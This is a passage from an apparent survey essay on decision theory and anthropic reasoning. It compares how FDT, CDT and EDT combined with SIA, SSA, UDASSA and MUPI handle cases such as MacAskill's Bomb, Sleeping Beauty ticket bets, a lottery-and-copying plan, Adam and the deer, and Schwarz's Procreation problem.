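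That reply helps a follower of CDT less than it seems to. Suppose she updates by SIA, cares about the real agent and expects to take the right box. The simulation and the real agent then both see a bomb, so she has a probability of about 1/2 of being the simulation. If she is the simulation, switching to the left box saves the real agent $100. If she is real, it costs her $999,900. Switching is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $999,900 = −$499,900, so she stays with the right box. If she instead expects to take the left box, she stays with that, because a simulation that switched would put a bomb in front of a real agent who is going to take the left box. Both policies are therefore stable, whereas in Transparent Newcomb only the better one was. Doubt about whether she is real makes it possible for her to take the left box, but gives her no reason to switch to it if she expects to take the right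 one. A follower of FDT chooses the simulation's act and the real agent's act together, so she compares the two policies directly and takes the left box.

A selfish agent has a simpler reason to take the right box, which is that she should act as if she were real, as in Newcomb's problem. Dai thinks this may partly explain MacAskill's intuition. UDT cannot accommodate selfish values, which Dai considers a problem for a theory of human choice but not for the design of an AI, since an AI doesn't need them. One commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would commit herself to the left box before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but could not say what was wrong with someone who had made no commitment and took the right box, unless such selfish values are a mistake.

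### A bomb without a simulation

MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation, but the objection also works if she instead scans the agent's brain and proves what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, without running anything that could have experiences. Everyone who sees the bomb is then real, so the reply that one might be the predicted agent fails, and followers of CDT and EDT who know how the prediction was made take the right-hand box.

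FDT still recommends the left box, because Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the predictor have an accurate representation of the agent's decision function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by comparing the predictor to someone who can predict a calculator's answer without simulating its circuits.

One could deny that such a predictor is possible. Another commenter suggested that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious agent this well must itself be conscious. If an agent who expects to take the left box gives even a one-in-a-billion probability that a conscious simulation saw the bomb, then under SIA she is still far more likely to be that simulation than a real victim of an error that happens once in a trillion trillion times. The same small probability doesn't help an agent who expects to take the right box. MacAskill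 can also stipulate that the agent is certain she is real, in which case Guaranteed Payoffs applies in full.

The remaining defence, Demski's, doesn't mention simulations. He holds that UDT aims at the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and that taking the left box is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a reliable procedure for putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do under that procedure. In Bomb, the procedure almost never puts an agent who would take the left box in front of a bomb.

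MacAskill finds this standard uncompelling. In his example, someone's prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches, but she has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, though avocado was better by the prior. Demski answered that a policy can respond to what she tastes, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" beats "choose avocado" by the prior too. This answers the sandwich example because the policy that was best in advance is still best for her once she has tasted both. It doesn't answer the bomb case, where following the policy that was best in advance kills an agent who has already seen the bomb.

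MacAskill would instead assess acts and dispositions separately. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, taking the right box can be the right act even if being someone who would take the left box is the right disposition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) also takes the issue out of decision theory. It treats a choice like the left box as a way of cooperating with one's past self, and holds that this gives the same practical advice and is much less counterintuitive. Dying to keep a promise is easier to understand than dying to save $100. But the last person in the universe may never have promised anything, and if she hasn't, this reading needs another reason for her to defer to her past self.

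The verdict also depends on extraordinary trust in the predictor. One commenter thought the agent was more likely to have been misinformed than to be witnessing a one in a trillion trillion error. An updateless agent can allow for this in her prior. Suppose burning is valued at −$1,000,000. If the prior chance that the bomb is there whatever she would choose exceeds 1 in 10,000, a policy of taking the left box costs more than $100 on average, so under FDT she should also pay the $100.

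## Which processes count as running the same procedure

In the Bomb case, a follower of FDT takes the left box because the predictor's conclusion depends on the same function as her own choice. MacAskill stipulates this dependence. Outside such puzzles, she has to work out for herself which copies, relatives, predictors and strangers depend on that function. Anthropic rules, EDT and FDT each rely on a different kind of resemblance, and an inexact copy can have one kind without another.

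### Evidence, choice and function

SIA depends on how many observers have the agent's evidence, and the minimal rule depends only on whether any do. EDT adds up the results for everyone whose choice is correlated with hers, whatever the reason. FDT adds up the results of everything that depends on the function she computes. An exact copy in an identical room has the same evidence, makes a correlated choice and computes the same function, so the basic versions of the earlier puzzles did not require distinguishing these conditions.

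A small example shows what happens when they differ. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once, however it lands. If it lands tails, they also wake a second woman. Anyone who wakes can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and all gains and losses go into one shared account. The table gives the highest price each agent will pay in four versions of the case.

| What the second woman shares with Beauty | Best plan made in advance | CDT with SIA | EDT with the minimal rule | FDT with the minimal rule |
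|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, choice and function | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Evidence only | $0.50 | $0.67 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Choice and function, but not evidence | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Evidence and choice, but not function | $0.50 or $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.50 |

All three agents match the best plan only when the second woman shares everything.

If the other woman shares only Beauty's evidence, she has the same memories and sees the same room but chooses by an unrelated method. Beauty's plan then determines one ticket on heads and one on tails, so Beauty should pay up to $0.50. SIA still raises her probability for tails to 2/3, so if she follows CDT she buys at $0.60, although the plan loses $0.10 on average. She could avoid this loss if she noticed how she was reasoning and knew that the other woman reasoned differently, because she could then rule out being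 the other woman.

In the version with different evidence, a lamp makes Beauty's room red or green at random, and on tails the other woman's room is the opposite colour. When Beauty sees red, she can rule out heads with a green lamp, so her probability for tails is 2/3 under either update rule. If the colour makes no difference to how the women choose, a follower of EDT or FDT also counts two tickets on tails and will pay up to $0.80 per ticket. Conitzer's example with white and black rooms uses the same mismatch.

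In the last version, a drug has given both women the same taste for gambling, but they decide by different procedures. This version has no single best plan. If Beauty plans to buy, that is evidence that the other woman will buy too, which supports a limit of $0.67. But the other woman's choice doesn't depend on Beauty's plan, which supports a limit of $0.50. So we can't use the best advance plan to judge between decision theories without first taking a view about what a plan controls.

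### Copies that are nearly the same

Suppose Beauty remembers eating porridge for breakfast, while her copy remembers toast. This difference seems irrelevant to a bet on a coin, but the FDT equation, read literally, gives them separate variables, because an agent sets the output of her function with her whole observation history as the input.

Soares distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her. A predictor might not know what she would draw on a blank page but still know that she would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because she reduces the problem to a few simple features before deciding. If Beauty and her copy both ignore breakfast when they simplify their problem, they run the same algorithm on the same input.

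On this view, the number of instances depends partly on how the agent thinks. Someone who lets breakfast influence her bets has fewer instances than someone who ignores it. Ignoring a detail when choosing but not when updating also brings back the $0.80 error. If Beauty ignores the lamp's colour both when choosing and when updating, the minimal rule leaves her probability for tails at 1/2, so she counts two tickets and pays at most $0.67 for each. But people normally think beliefs should reflect all of one's evidence, and getting the right price for a ticket is a weak reason to discard some of it.

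People who reason the same way from relevantly different evidence, as the guard and the inmate do, are harder to classify. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT gives a different output for her problem. If its outputs for other problems may change too, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because a different act has advantages in another problem.

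In Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have children, FDT's recommendation depends on how likely it is that the man's father ran the same procedure. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 60 and not existing at 0. Let q be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own. Assume that if it did not, his father would have had him anyway. The output "have children" is then worth 60, and the output "have none" is worth (1 − q) × 100. If q is above 0.4, FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT has no children and has a life worth 100.

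A commenter objected that an unbroken line of such fathers could never have begun, since the first would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he never meant the match between father and son to be certain, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

FDT advises the man to have children only if he and his father count as facing the same problem. Their histories differ, so under the literal equation they have separate variables and he can stay childless. But the same standard also separates twins who ate different breakfasts, so FDT would no longer recommend that they cooperate.

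A noisy copy is easier to handle. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken subjunctive dependence without removing it, just as one calculator's answer is a good guide to another's even though a cosmic ray might corrupt either. Suppose the second woman is a copy who does the opposite of what Beauty's function outputs 10% of the time. If the output changes from "refuse" to "buy", the chance that the copy buys rises from 10% to 90%, so she counts as 0.8 of an instance. The most Beauty should pay for the ticket is then 1.8/2.8, or about $0.64. Under SIA the copy counts as one whole observer, so a follower of CDT pays up to $0.67. To correct this, the agent could also give the copy a weight of 0.8 in her own beliefs, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's method allows, but then those beliefs no longer come from counting observers.

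### Predictors who use another method

A predictor may also reach the right answer without reproducing any of the agent's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor asks only where people come from. Or the predictor might paint one of the boxes green because she knows the agent finds green hard to resist. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors would work in ways like these, and that their success would count as mere correlation under FDT, which would therefore recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that followers of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

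Using a different method doesn't by itself break the connection. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that two calculators of different designs can depend on the same sum. A predictor who proves what the agent will do, without imitating her thoughts, would also have reached a different conclusion if the agent's function had a different output, while the predictor who asks about nationality would not. This difference is what matters for FDT, even if the two predictors are equally accurate.

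MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between processes that run the agent's decision procedure and processes that merely correlate with its output. Suppose a lesion-like condition makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone examines people for the condition and puts the money in box B if she sees that it will make them take one box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box, though the condition still determines both the choice and whether the money is there. We can imagine a series of cases between these two in which the examiner understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

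If dependence comes in degrees, this reversal is less strange. Let d be the amount by which the output "one box" raises the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is better when d × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so the advice changes at d = 0.001. Every theory that maximizes expected utility has such thresholds, and near them the two acts have nearly equal expected utility. But this reply works only if d has a definite value in each case, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for finding it.

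### Whether anything settles which function a process computes

MacAskill's deeper objection is that no fact determines whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the foreign calculator works out each sum and reports its negative. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are only the two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of her, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

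In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critic restates the problem with more familiar pairs, such as two brothers or two successive versions of the AI model Claude. The critic sees no way to tell whether changing the algorithm of one member of a pair would change the other's.

The minus sign is the weaker part of the objection. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of that critique is that anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. If 2 + 2 had been 5, ours would have shown 5 and the foreign one −5. Likewise, an agent in Newcomb's problem has to know whether box B would be full if she took one box, but she doesn't have to name the simulation's function. Relabelling the simulation's output doesn't affect what the predictor puts in the box.

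MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if some mapping matches its states to the steps of the computation, and a complicated process can be mapped in a great many ways. Part of the US economy might happen to match the steps of an FDT agent's algorithm. If the agent supposed that her function had a different output, she would have to suppose that the economy was different too, although it has nothing to do with her choice. Requiring that the process would also have given the right outputs on other inputs excludes many of these accidental matches, but it assumes facts about what would have happened, and those are close to the facts FDT already needed an account of.

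Schwarz has a related worry about supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from a supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, box B would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. The agent's probabilities also become incoherent if she stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. MacAskill adds that if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336, the laws of nature would presumably be so different that there would be no atoms. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also treats this problem as separate from the objection that FDT gives counterintuitive advice.

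Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, since that supposition is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant where she asks what would happen if she used a different function. They rejected it because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts the other one instead, so she still needs to know who those predictors are. Schwarz's proposal avoids the impossible supposition, but the agent must still decide which processes count as running her procedure.

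### A boundary like the reference class

A supporter of SSA has a similar problem, since no fact about chimpanzees seems to settle whether they belong to the reference class in the red-jacket case. A follower of FDT must decide whether someone who ate a different breakfast, or has a different role or father, runs the same procedure as she does. In the ticket example, her price limit varies between $0.50 and $0.67, depending on her answer.

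The other theories also have to draw some boundaries. Users of SIA must say when two physical processes count as two observers. Under the minimal rule, a difference as small as the colour of a lamp can change Beauty's credence. Users of EDT don't need a theory of computation, but they do need prior beliefs about how their choices correlate with other people's.

FDT's boundary has one advantage over SSA's because experiments can bear on it. Researchers can give a predictor many machines with different decision rules and see whether her forecasts depend on those rules or on something else, such as the machines' colour. No comparable experiment would show whether chimpanzees belong in a reference class. The advantage is greatest for predictors and copies that someone can test, and small for a stranger on the other side of the universe who may or may not reason as the agent does.

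### What the agent has to know

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have a theory of which processes compute which functions. They say in a footnote that their talk of a function that several decision makers implement is only meant to simplify the exposition, and that they take no view on whether such objects exist. The important assumption is that an agent who imagines choosing differently also imagines changes in everything that depends on her output, and in nothing else.

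She therefore needs to model only how this predictor's forecast would change, not how all of mathematics would. Yudkowsky and Soares think people already do this fairly well, since they often notice when someone is predicting them and allow for it. They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, without knowing whether it is. A model can also exclude accidental similarities. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

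This answers the demand for a complete theory of computation, but someone still has to build the model. Followers of CDT also need a graph, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They are also unsure whether Pearl's framework can represent these kinds of dependence satisfactorily.

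Experiments can't fill the gap completely. A researcher can enter the same series of sums into two calculators, and if the displays keep matching, that is evidence that both machines add. But she can't change what 6,288 + 1,048 equals to see what else changes. MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note for this reason. That is a fair description of the general theory, but the problem matters less in puzzles about exact copies, where people who disagree about what to do usually agree about who is a copy.

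### Weighting observers by how hard they are to find

Some researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question of who counts with a matter of degree. UDASSA, an approach that Wei Dai originated on a mailing list in the late 1990s, does this for observers. The name combines the universal distribution with the Absolute Self-Selection Assumption. *Summary of UDASSA* defines the universal distribution by imagining an abstract computer that runs a random program. The weight, or *measure*, of a string of bits is the probability that the computer outputs that string. If the shortest program that does so is K bits long, the measure is roughly

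1/2ᴷ.

The Absolute Self-Selection Assumption extends SSA from observers to observer-moments. A person using UDASSA expects to be a given observer-moment with probability proportional to the measure of the information that makes it up.

According to *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, the shortest program for an observer-moment probably has two parts, one that runs the universe and one that locates the observer in it. If these take W and L bits, the observer's weight is about 1/2ᵂ⁺ᴸ. Two copies that are equally easy to find together have twice the weight of one, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3, as under SIA. But if locating the second tails waking takes three more bits than locating either of the others, that waking has an eighth of the weight of each, and her credence in heads is 1/(1 + 1 + 1/8), or about 0.47.

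The weights also keep the total weight of an infinite population finite. If the program needs n bits to locate the nth copy in an infinite series, the copies' weights are proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. An infinite world therefore doesn't automatically outweigh a finite one, although it does under SIA.

Christiano applied UDASSA to a puzzle about splitting a computer. Suppose a computer with wires two atoms thick is running a simulated person, and someone splits it lengthwise into two working computers with wires one atom thick. There seem to be two people afterwards, but it's hard to say when the second appeared. On Christiano's account, the total weight never changes. A program can locate the person in the thick computer by pointing to either layer, so the thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones together.

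So a simulated person on the thick computer has twice the weight of one on a thin computer, although the two feel the same. Dai asked whether such a person would be indifferent between moving to a thin computer and tossing a coin to decide whether to be shut down. Most people would surely prefer to move. This doubling also depends on the assumption that the shortest program locates people by pointing to atoms. If it pointed to whole computers or patterns of cause and effect, thickness might not matter.

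This uncertainty affects nearly every application of UDASSA. UDASSA defines an observer's weight precisely, but the weight's value remains uncertain because no program can calculate K for every string, and K depends on the choice of abstract computer. For example, if the shortest locating program picked an observer at random from everyone in the world, each tails waking would get half the weight of the heads waking, and Beauty would be a halfer.

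UDASSA also doesn't settle what an observer's choice controls. Suppose Beauty's three wakings are equally easy to find. If she follows FDT, using UDASSA to assign probabilities and then counting both tickets on tails, she still pays up to $0.80. In a comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Dai recalled using this approach to anthropics before giving it up in favour of UDT. He has suggested that an updateless agent could use the weights to decide how much to care about each observer-moment, and could adjust them to fit her other values. Beauty would then count each ticket once, but if a computer needed three more bits to find the second tails waking, that waking would have an eighth of the weight and she would pay only about $0.53. Those extra bits are hard to defend as a reason to care less about a person.

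### Conditioning on functional similarity

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, replaces sameness of function with a graded measure. In the framework it presents, MUPI, an agent doesn't treat its own policy as separate from the world. Each of its hypotheses is a whole "universe" made up of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν, which may contain other agents. If w is the agent's prior, the degree of functional similarity in a universe is

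S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))].

This is zero if the agent considers its policy and its environment independent, and positive if it considers the combination more likely than that.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, 1/2 to its twin cooperating, and 0.45 to both cooperating. If the two choices were independent, the probability of both cooperating would be 0.25, so S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. The twin cooperates with probability 0.9 given that the agent cooperates, and 0.1 given that the agent defects. In the paper's version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. If S were zero, the expected payoffs would be 1 from cooperating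 and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

The similarity can come from program length. A universe with two agents that share a subroutine takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the program contains the subroutine only once. S is then roughly the sum of the lengths of the shortest programs for the policy and for the environment, minus the length of the shortest program for both together, plus a constant. Meulemans and colleagues, who developed the framework, prove that a prior favouring short programs in this way always connects an agent's policy with its environment, whichever abstract computer defines the lengths. So the agent has a reason to expect similar agents to act alike even if nobody has told it who its copies are.

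The agent also doesn't have to suppose a mathematical falsehood in this framework. It doesn't know which policy it is running, so it can evaluate an act using ordinary conditional probabilities, by conditioning on that act and discarding the universes in which it would do something else. Meulemans and colleagues present this as a way to get the cooperation that FDT is meant to produce without using logical counterfactuals.

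MUPI is a form of EDT, however, so it shares EDT's difficulty with the smoking lesion. S measures any connection in the agent's beliefs, as acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, and a prior could connect policies with environments that don't resemble them at all. The amount of similarity also depends on the abstract computer and on how one encodes programs for it, so there is still a boundary, which is now part of the prior.

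An agent with a bad prior may never correct it. If the agent believes that any departure from its present policy would be evidence of living in a universe with very low rewards, it will never depart and never discover its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look best. The ideal agents are also impossible to compute, and they predict one another consistently only because they all consult the same idealized oracle. Approximations that real machines could run would probably lack the guarantees.

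MUPI doesn't prevent double counting either, because the agent updates on its whole history before it conditions on an act. If its reward were the total winnings of all its copies, and it believed that the copies with the same reading would bet as it did, it would accept Christiano's calculator bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

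## Choices that change how many observers there are

In the calculator bet, N copies of the agent exist whatever she decides, so her choice affects only what they win. But an agent who can copy herself or have children also chooses how many observers there will be. If she updates on her own situation, her choice can seem to change the odds of events it does not influence, such as a lottery draw or the path of a deer.

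### Buying a ticket and copying the buyer

A commenter on Christiano's post about the calculator bet described an agent who cares only about how much money reaches a certain charity. She has $10, which she can donate or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. She can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. Her plan, "buy and copy", is to buy the ticket and, if it wins, make 1,000 copies with exactly the thoughts and memories she has while making this decision.

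Someone with those thoughts may be the original before the draw or a copy made after a win. If she follows EDT and SIA, she supposes that she adopts the plan and weights each result by the number of observers in her present state:

- If the ticket wins, there are 1,001 such observers, so winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01.
- If it loses, there is one, so losing has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
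- The probability of a win is therefore 10.01/(10.01 + 0.99) = 0.91.

The plan seems to be worth 0.91 × $100 = $91, compared with $10 for donating the money, so she buys the ticket. At the prior probability of winning, the plan is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1, so the charity loses $9 on average. The commenter considered this a fairly decisive argument against combining EDT with SIA, though perhaps some adjustment could make the combination work. With m copies instead of 1,000, the probability of a win is (m + 1)/(m + 100), so 11 copies are enough to make buying look better than donating.

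The 91% corresponds to a real frequency. If 100 agents carry out the plan, on average one wins and makes 1,000 copies. Of the 1,100 observers who think they are deciding, 1,001 are the winner and her copies. But the charity receives $100 from the whole group, when it could have received $1,000.

A follower of CDT who updates by SIA donates the $10. If she expected to carry out the plan, she would assign a probability of 1/11 to being the original. If she is a copy, the draw is over and her act changes nothing. If she is the original, buying costs the charity $9 on average, so buying is worth about −$0.82 to her overall.

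The EDT agent's calculation has a general form. Let p(w) be the prior probability of world w, n(w, a) the number of observers in w who share her evidence if she does a, and v(w, a) the total payoff. She ranks acts by

Σ p(w) × n(w, a) × v(w, a) / Σ p(w) × n(w, a).

If her choice does not affect n, the denominator is the same for every act, and the worst she can do is double count. If it does affect n, she can make a good world more probable by planning to fill it with copies of herself. She doesn't need a ticket to do this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stranger has left the charity $100 in his will. A plan to make 1,000 copies of her present self if he has done so raises her expectation from $1 to $91. She would therefore spend up to $90 of the charity's money on the copying, even though the copying does nothing for the charity.

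### Adam and the deer

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) drew a similar result from SSA. In his example, Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of getting up to hunt, so he and Eve, who have a foolproof way of producing a child, firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past.

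Let p be the prior probability of the deer, and N the number of people who will ever live if it doesn't come. With all people in the reference class, the likelihood of being one of the first two is 1 if the deer comes and 2/N if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem,

P(deer | I am one of the first two) = p / (p + (1 − p) × 2/N).

If p is 1/1,000 and N is 2 billion, the chance that no deer comes is about one in a million, so Adam can expect a deer to come even if he stays in bed.

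The figure of 1/1,000 is Adam's own credence. For all Adam knows, there is a wounded deer nearby that is very likely to pass, so SSA doesn't contradict a chance that he knows. SSA does contradict known chances in other cases, such as Carlsmith's example of a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. God will create a million more people if the coin lands one way, so someone who uses SSA is almost certain that it will land the other way.

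Bostrom himself replies in *Observation Selection Theory* that SSA gives Adam no reason to believe in paranormal causation. Adam's resolution is evidence about the deer, given that he knows he is one of the first two people, but it does not cause the deer to come. The philosopher John Leslie accepts what remains of the paradox.

This reply helps a follower of CDT, who has no reason to make a resolution that won't cause a deer to appear, but it doesn't help a follower of EDT. Suppose Adam values a deer at his door at 1, a morning's hunting at 0 and expulsion from Eden at −100. With the prior probability of 0.001 that a deer comes, the resolution is worth 0.001 × 1 − 0.999 × 100 ≈ −99.9. But under SSA, the deer will almost certainly come conditional on his making the resolution, so its expected value under EDT is nearly 1 and he makes it.

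Carlsmith complains that SSA leads people to expect to move boulders with their minds. In his example, you are alone with a puppy, a boulder is rolling towards it, and you have a button that creates a trillion people. You resolve to press the button unless the boulder swerves. If the prior probability of a swerve is one in a million, SSA raises the odds to about a million to one in favour. Carlsmith accepts that a choice can matter without causing anything. He would tell you to press the button if a nearly infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy if and only if she predicted that you would press. But nothing of that kind connects your resolution to the boulder.

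### Who shares the evidence

Bostrom later found a way to avoid these results. He noticed that SSA's paradoxes arise when the hypotheses differ in how many observers they imply, and he proposed that different observer-moments may use different reference classes. In his example, a machine creates a person with a black beard and a person with a white beard if a coin lands heads, and only the one with a black beard if it lands tails. Whoever is created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see their beards. If all the observer-moments are in one class, the moments in which someone knows they have a black beard make up a quarter of the class on heads and half of it on tails, so a person who sees a black beard has credence 1/3 in heads. If those moments have their own class, they make up all of it on either outcome, and the person's credence is 1/2.

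Similarly, if Adam's class excludes his descendants, the deer keeps its probability of 1/1,000. Carlsmith objects to adjusting reference classes to get the results one wants. Bostrom separates the observer-moments because they differ in what they know about the question at hand. But someone who separates them this way is using the minimal rule, so she learns nothing from her red jacket.

SIA removes the effect without requiring a choice of reference class. Exactly one person has Adam's evidence whether or not the deer comes, so that evidence is equally likely either way. His descendants don't count, because they know they are not Adam. In the lottery, however, the extra observers all think they are the buyer, so SIA counts them all.

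| Rule | Deer, if Adam makes the resolution | Win, if the agent adopts the plan |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.1% | 91% |
| SSA, with everyone in the class | 99.9999% | 91% |
| Minimal-reference-class SSA | 0.1% | 1% |

SSA with a wide reference class produces both effects. In a world with billions of other people, adding 1,000 copies of the buyer barely changes the total number of observers, but it multiplies the share who have the buyer's evidence by about 1,000.

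Carlsmith asks whether SIA also implies that people can move boulders. He imagines you building a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, and then going into one yourself. According to SIA, once inside, you should be almost certain that the boulder swerved. Before you go in, you should expect it to roll on as usual, just as Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday. Carlsmith finds this easier to accept than what SSA implies, because your plan doesn't change what you expect while you are making it.

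That reassurance does not apply to buy and copy. The copies have the planner's state of mind from when she chooses the plan, not a later one, so the plan changes what she expects at that moment.

### Two orders of updating under FDT

A follower of FDT who uses the prior and conditions on nothing avoids both effects. The winning number does not depend on the output of her decision function, so buy and copy is worth $1 to her and she donates the $10. The deer's path doesn't depend on Adam's function either. He values the resolution at −99.9 and gets up to hunt. (Anthropic decision theory also uses only the prior, though Armstrong left Adam and Eve to a later paper.)

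If she does condition, the result depends on when. She might set her output first and then condition on her observation, as Yudkowsky and Soares's expression for the full box would require. Setting the output to "buy and copy" puts 1,001 instances of her in the world where the ticket wins. When she then uses SIA to condition on being one of the observers in her state, the probability of a win rises to 91%, and she buys. The do operator had kept the draw independent of her choice, but the number of observers in her state depends on both, so conditioning on being one of them makes the draw and her choice dependent again.

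She might instead update first, then set her output and recalculate only what depends on it, as a follower of TDT does. Her beliefs then depend on what she expects to choose. If she expects to donate, she expects no copies, so she puts the probability of a win at 1% and donates. If she expects to buy and copy, she puts it at 91%. Buying then seems worth $91, compared with $10 for donating, so she buys.

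This second expectation is unstable. If the probability of a win is fixed at 91%, making the copies gains her nothing, so if they cost anything she would rather buy the ticket and not make them. Once she expects not to make them, the probability of a win falls to 1% and she donates after all.

### When the choice settles whether the agent exists

The minimal rule is safe in the lottery because at least one observer has the agent's evidence whether she wins or loses, but it doesn't protect her when her choice determines whether any such observer exists. In Fallenstein's harmful button case, Omega's prediction determines whether anyone holds the button in a world where humanity flourished or in one where it died out. Here n(w, a) is always 1 or 0, so SIA and the minimal rule agree. Under either rule, an agent who recalculates her beliefs for each act presses the button, because pressing it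 is evidence that humanity flourished.

Fallenstein looked for a better way to update in such cases. One candidate excludes a world only if the agent would not be there under any policy, but its result can depend on which acts the agent considers. Another keeps the prior but imitates updating by assigning zero utility to every outcome in which nobody is in the agent's situation.

Under the second candidate, she should still press the button. Suppose a flourishing humanity has value 1,000 and the harm to her has value −1. If she would press, she holds the button in a flourishing world with probability 0.495 and in a ruined one with probability 0.005, so pressing is worth 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 ≈ 494.5. If she would not press, the probabilities are swapped, and refusing is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

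It also makes her choices depend on where zero falls on her utility scale. Suppose Omega creates an agent if and only if it predicts that she will press a certain button. By this method, she presses if the world with her in it has a utility above zero. But the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If that world has a utility of 5, she presses. Subtracting 10 from the utility of every outcome leaves her preferences unchanged, but the world now has a utility of −5, so she refuses.

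Fallenstein concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general, and that agents should choose using the prior. The button case doesn't justify so broad a conclusion. A follower of CDT who updates on having the button doesn't press it, because pressing it can't save humanity. A follower of FDT who updates before she sets her output doesn't press it either. The case is a strong argument against recalculating one's beliefs separately for each act, but that is only one way of updating.

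Schwarz's Procreation problem, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, challenges evaluating choices by the prior. The man's existence may depend on his own output, because his father may have followed FDT when making the same choice. If the probability that his father did so is 1/2, "have children" is worth 60 by the prior and "have none" is worth 50, so FDT recommends having children, which makes him miserable. If he instead sets the output to "have none" and then conditions on his existence, he infers that his father did not follow FDT. Having no children is then worth 100, so he has none.

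A defender of FDT replied that the question "should I have children?" is misleading when the man might not exist. If we assume that he exists and that his father certainly ran the same procedure, then his father had children and so will he, so he has nothing to decide. The obvious retort is that the man knows he exists. Schwarz adds that if FDT recommends having children, the man's existence is some evidence that his father followed FDT. For example, if the initial probability that his father followed FDT is 1/2, and fathers who don't follow it have children only half the time, his existence raises that probability to 2/3.

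Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude the case as unfair, because the son's existence depends on what his father did. They say that FDT appears to be superior in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her own behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This defence is awkward, though, because a son who follows FDT treats his father's choice as a result of his own output. Schwarz makes a related objection, that FDT requires an agent to suppose a change in what the theory recommends to everyone, although she is responsible only for her own dispositions.

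| Method | Buy and copy | Button | Procreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT with the prior | Donates | Doesn't press | Has children |
| FDT, sets the output and then conditions by SIA | Buys and copies | Presses | Has none |
| FDT, updates by SIA and then sets the output | Donates, if copying costs anything | Doesn't press | Does what he expects to do |
| CDT with SIA | Donates | Doesn't press | Has none |

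In the third row, a man who expects to have children still thinks there is a 50% chance that his father's choice depended on the same output, so he has children. If he expects to have none, he infers that his father chose in some other way, and he has none.

### What a defender of updating can say

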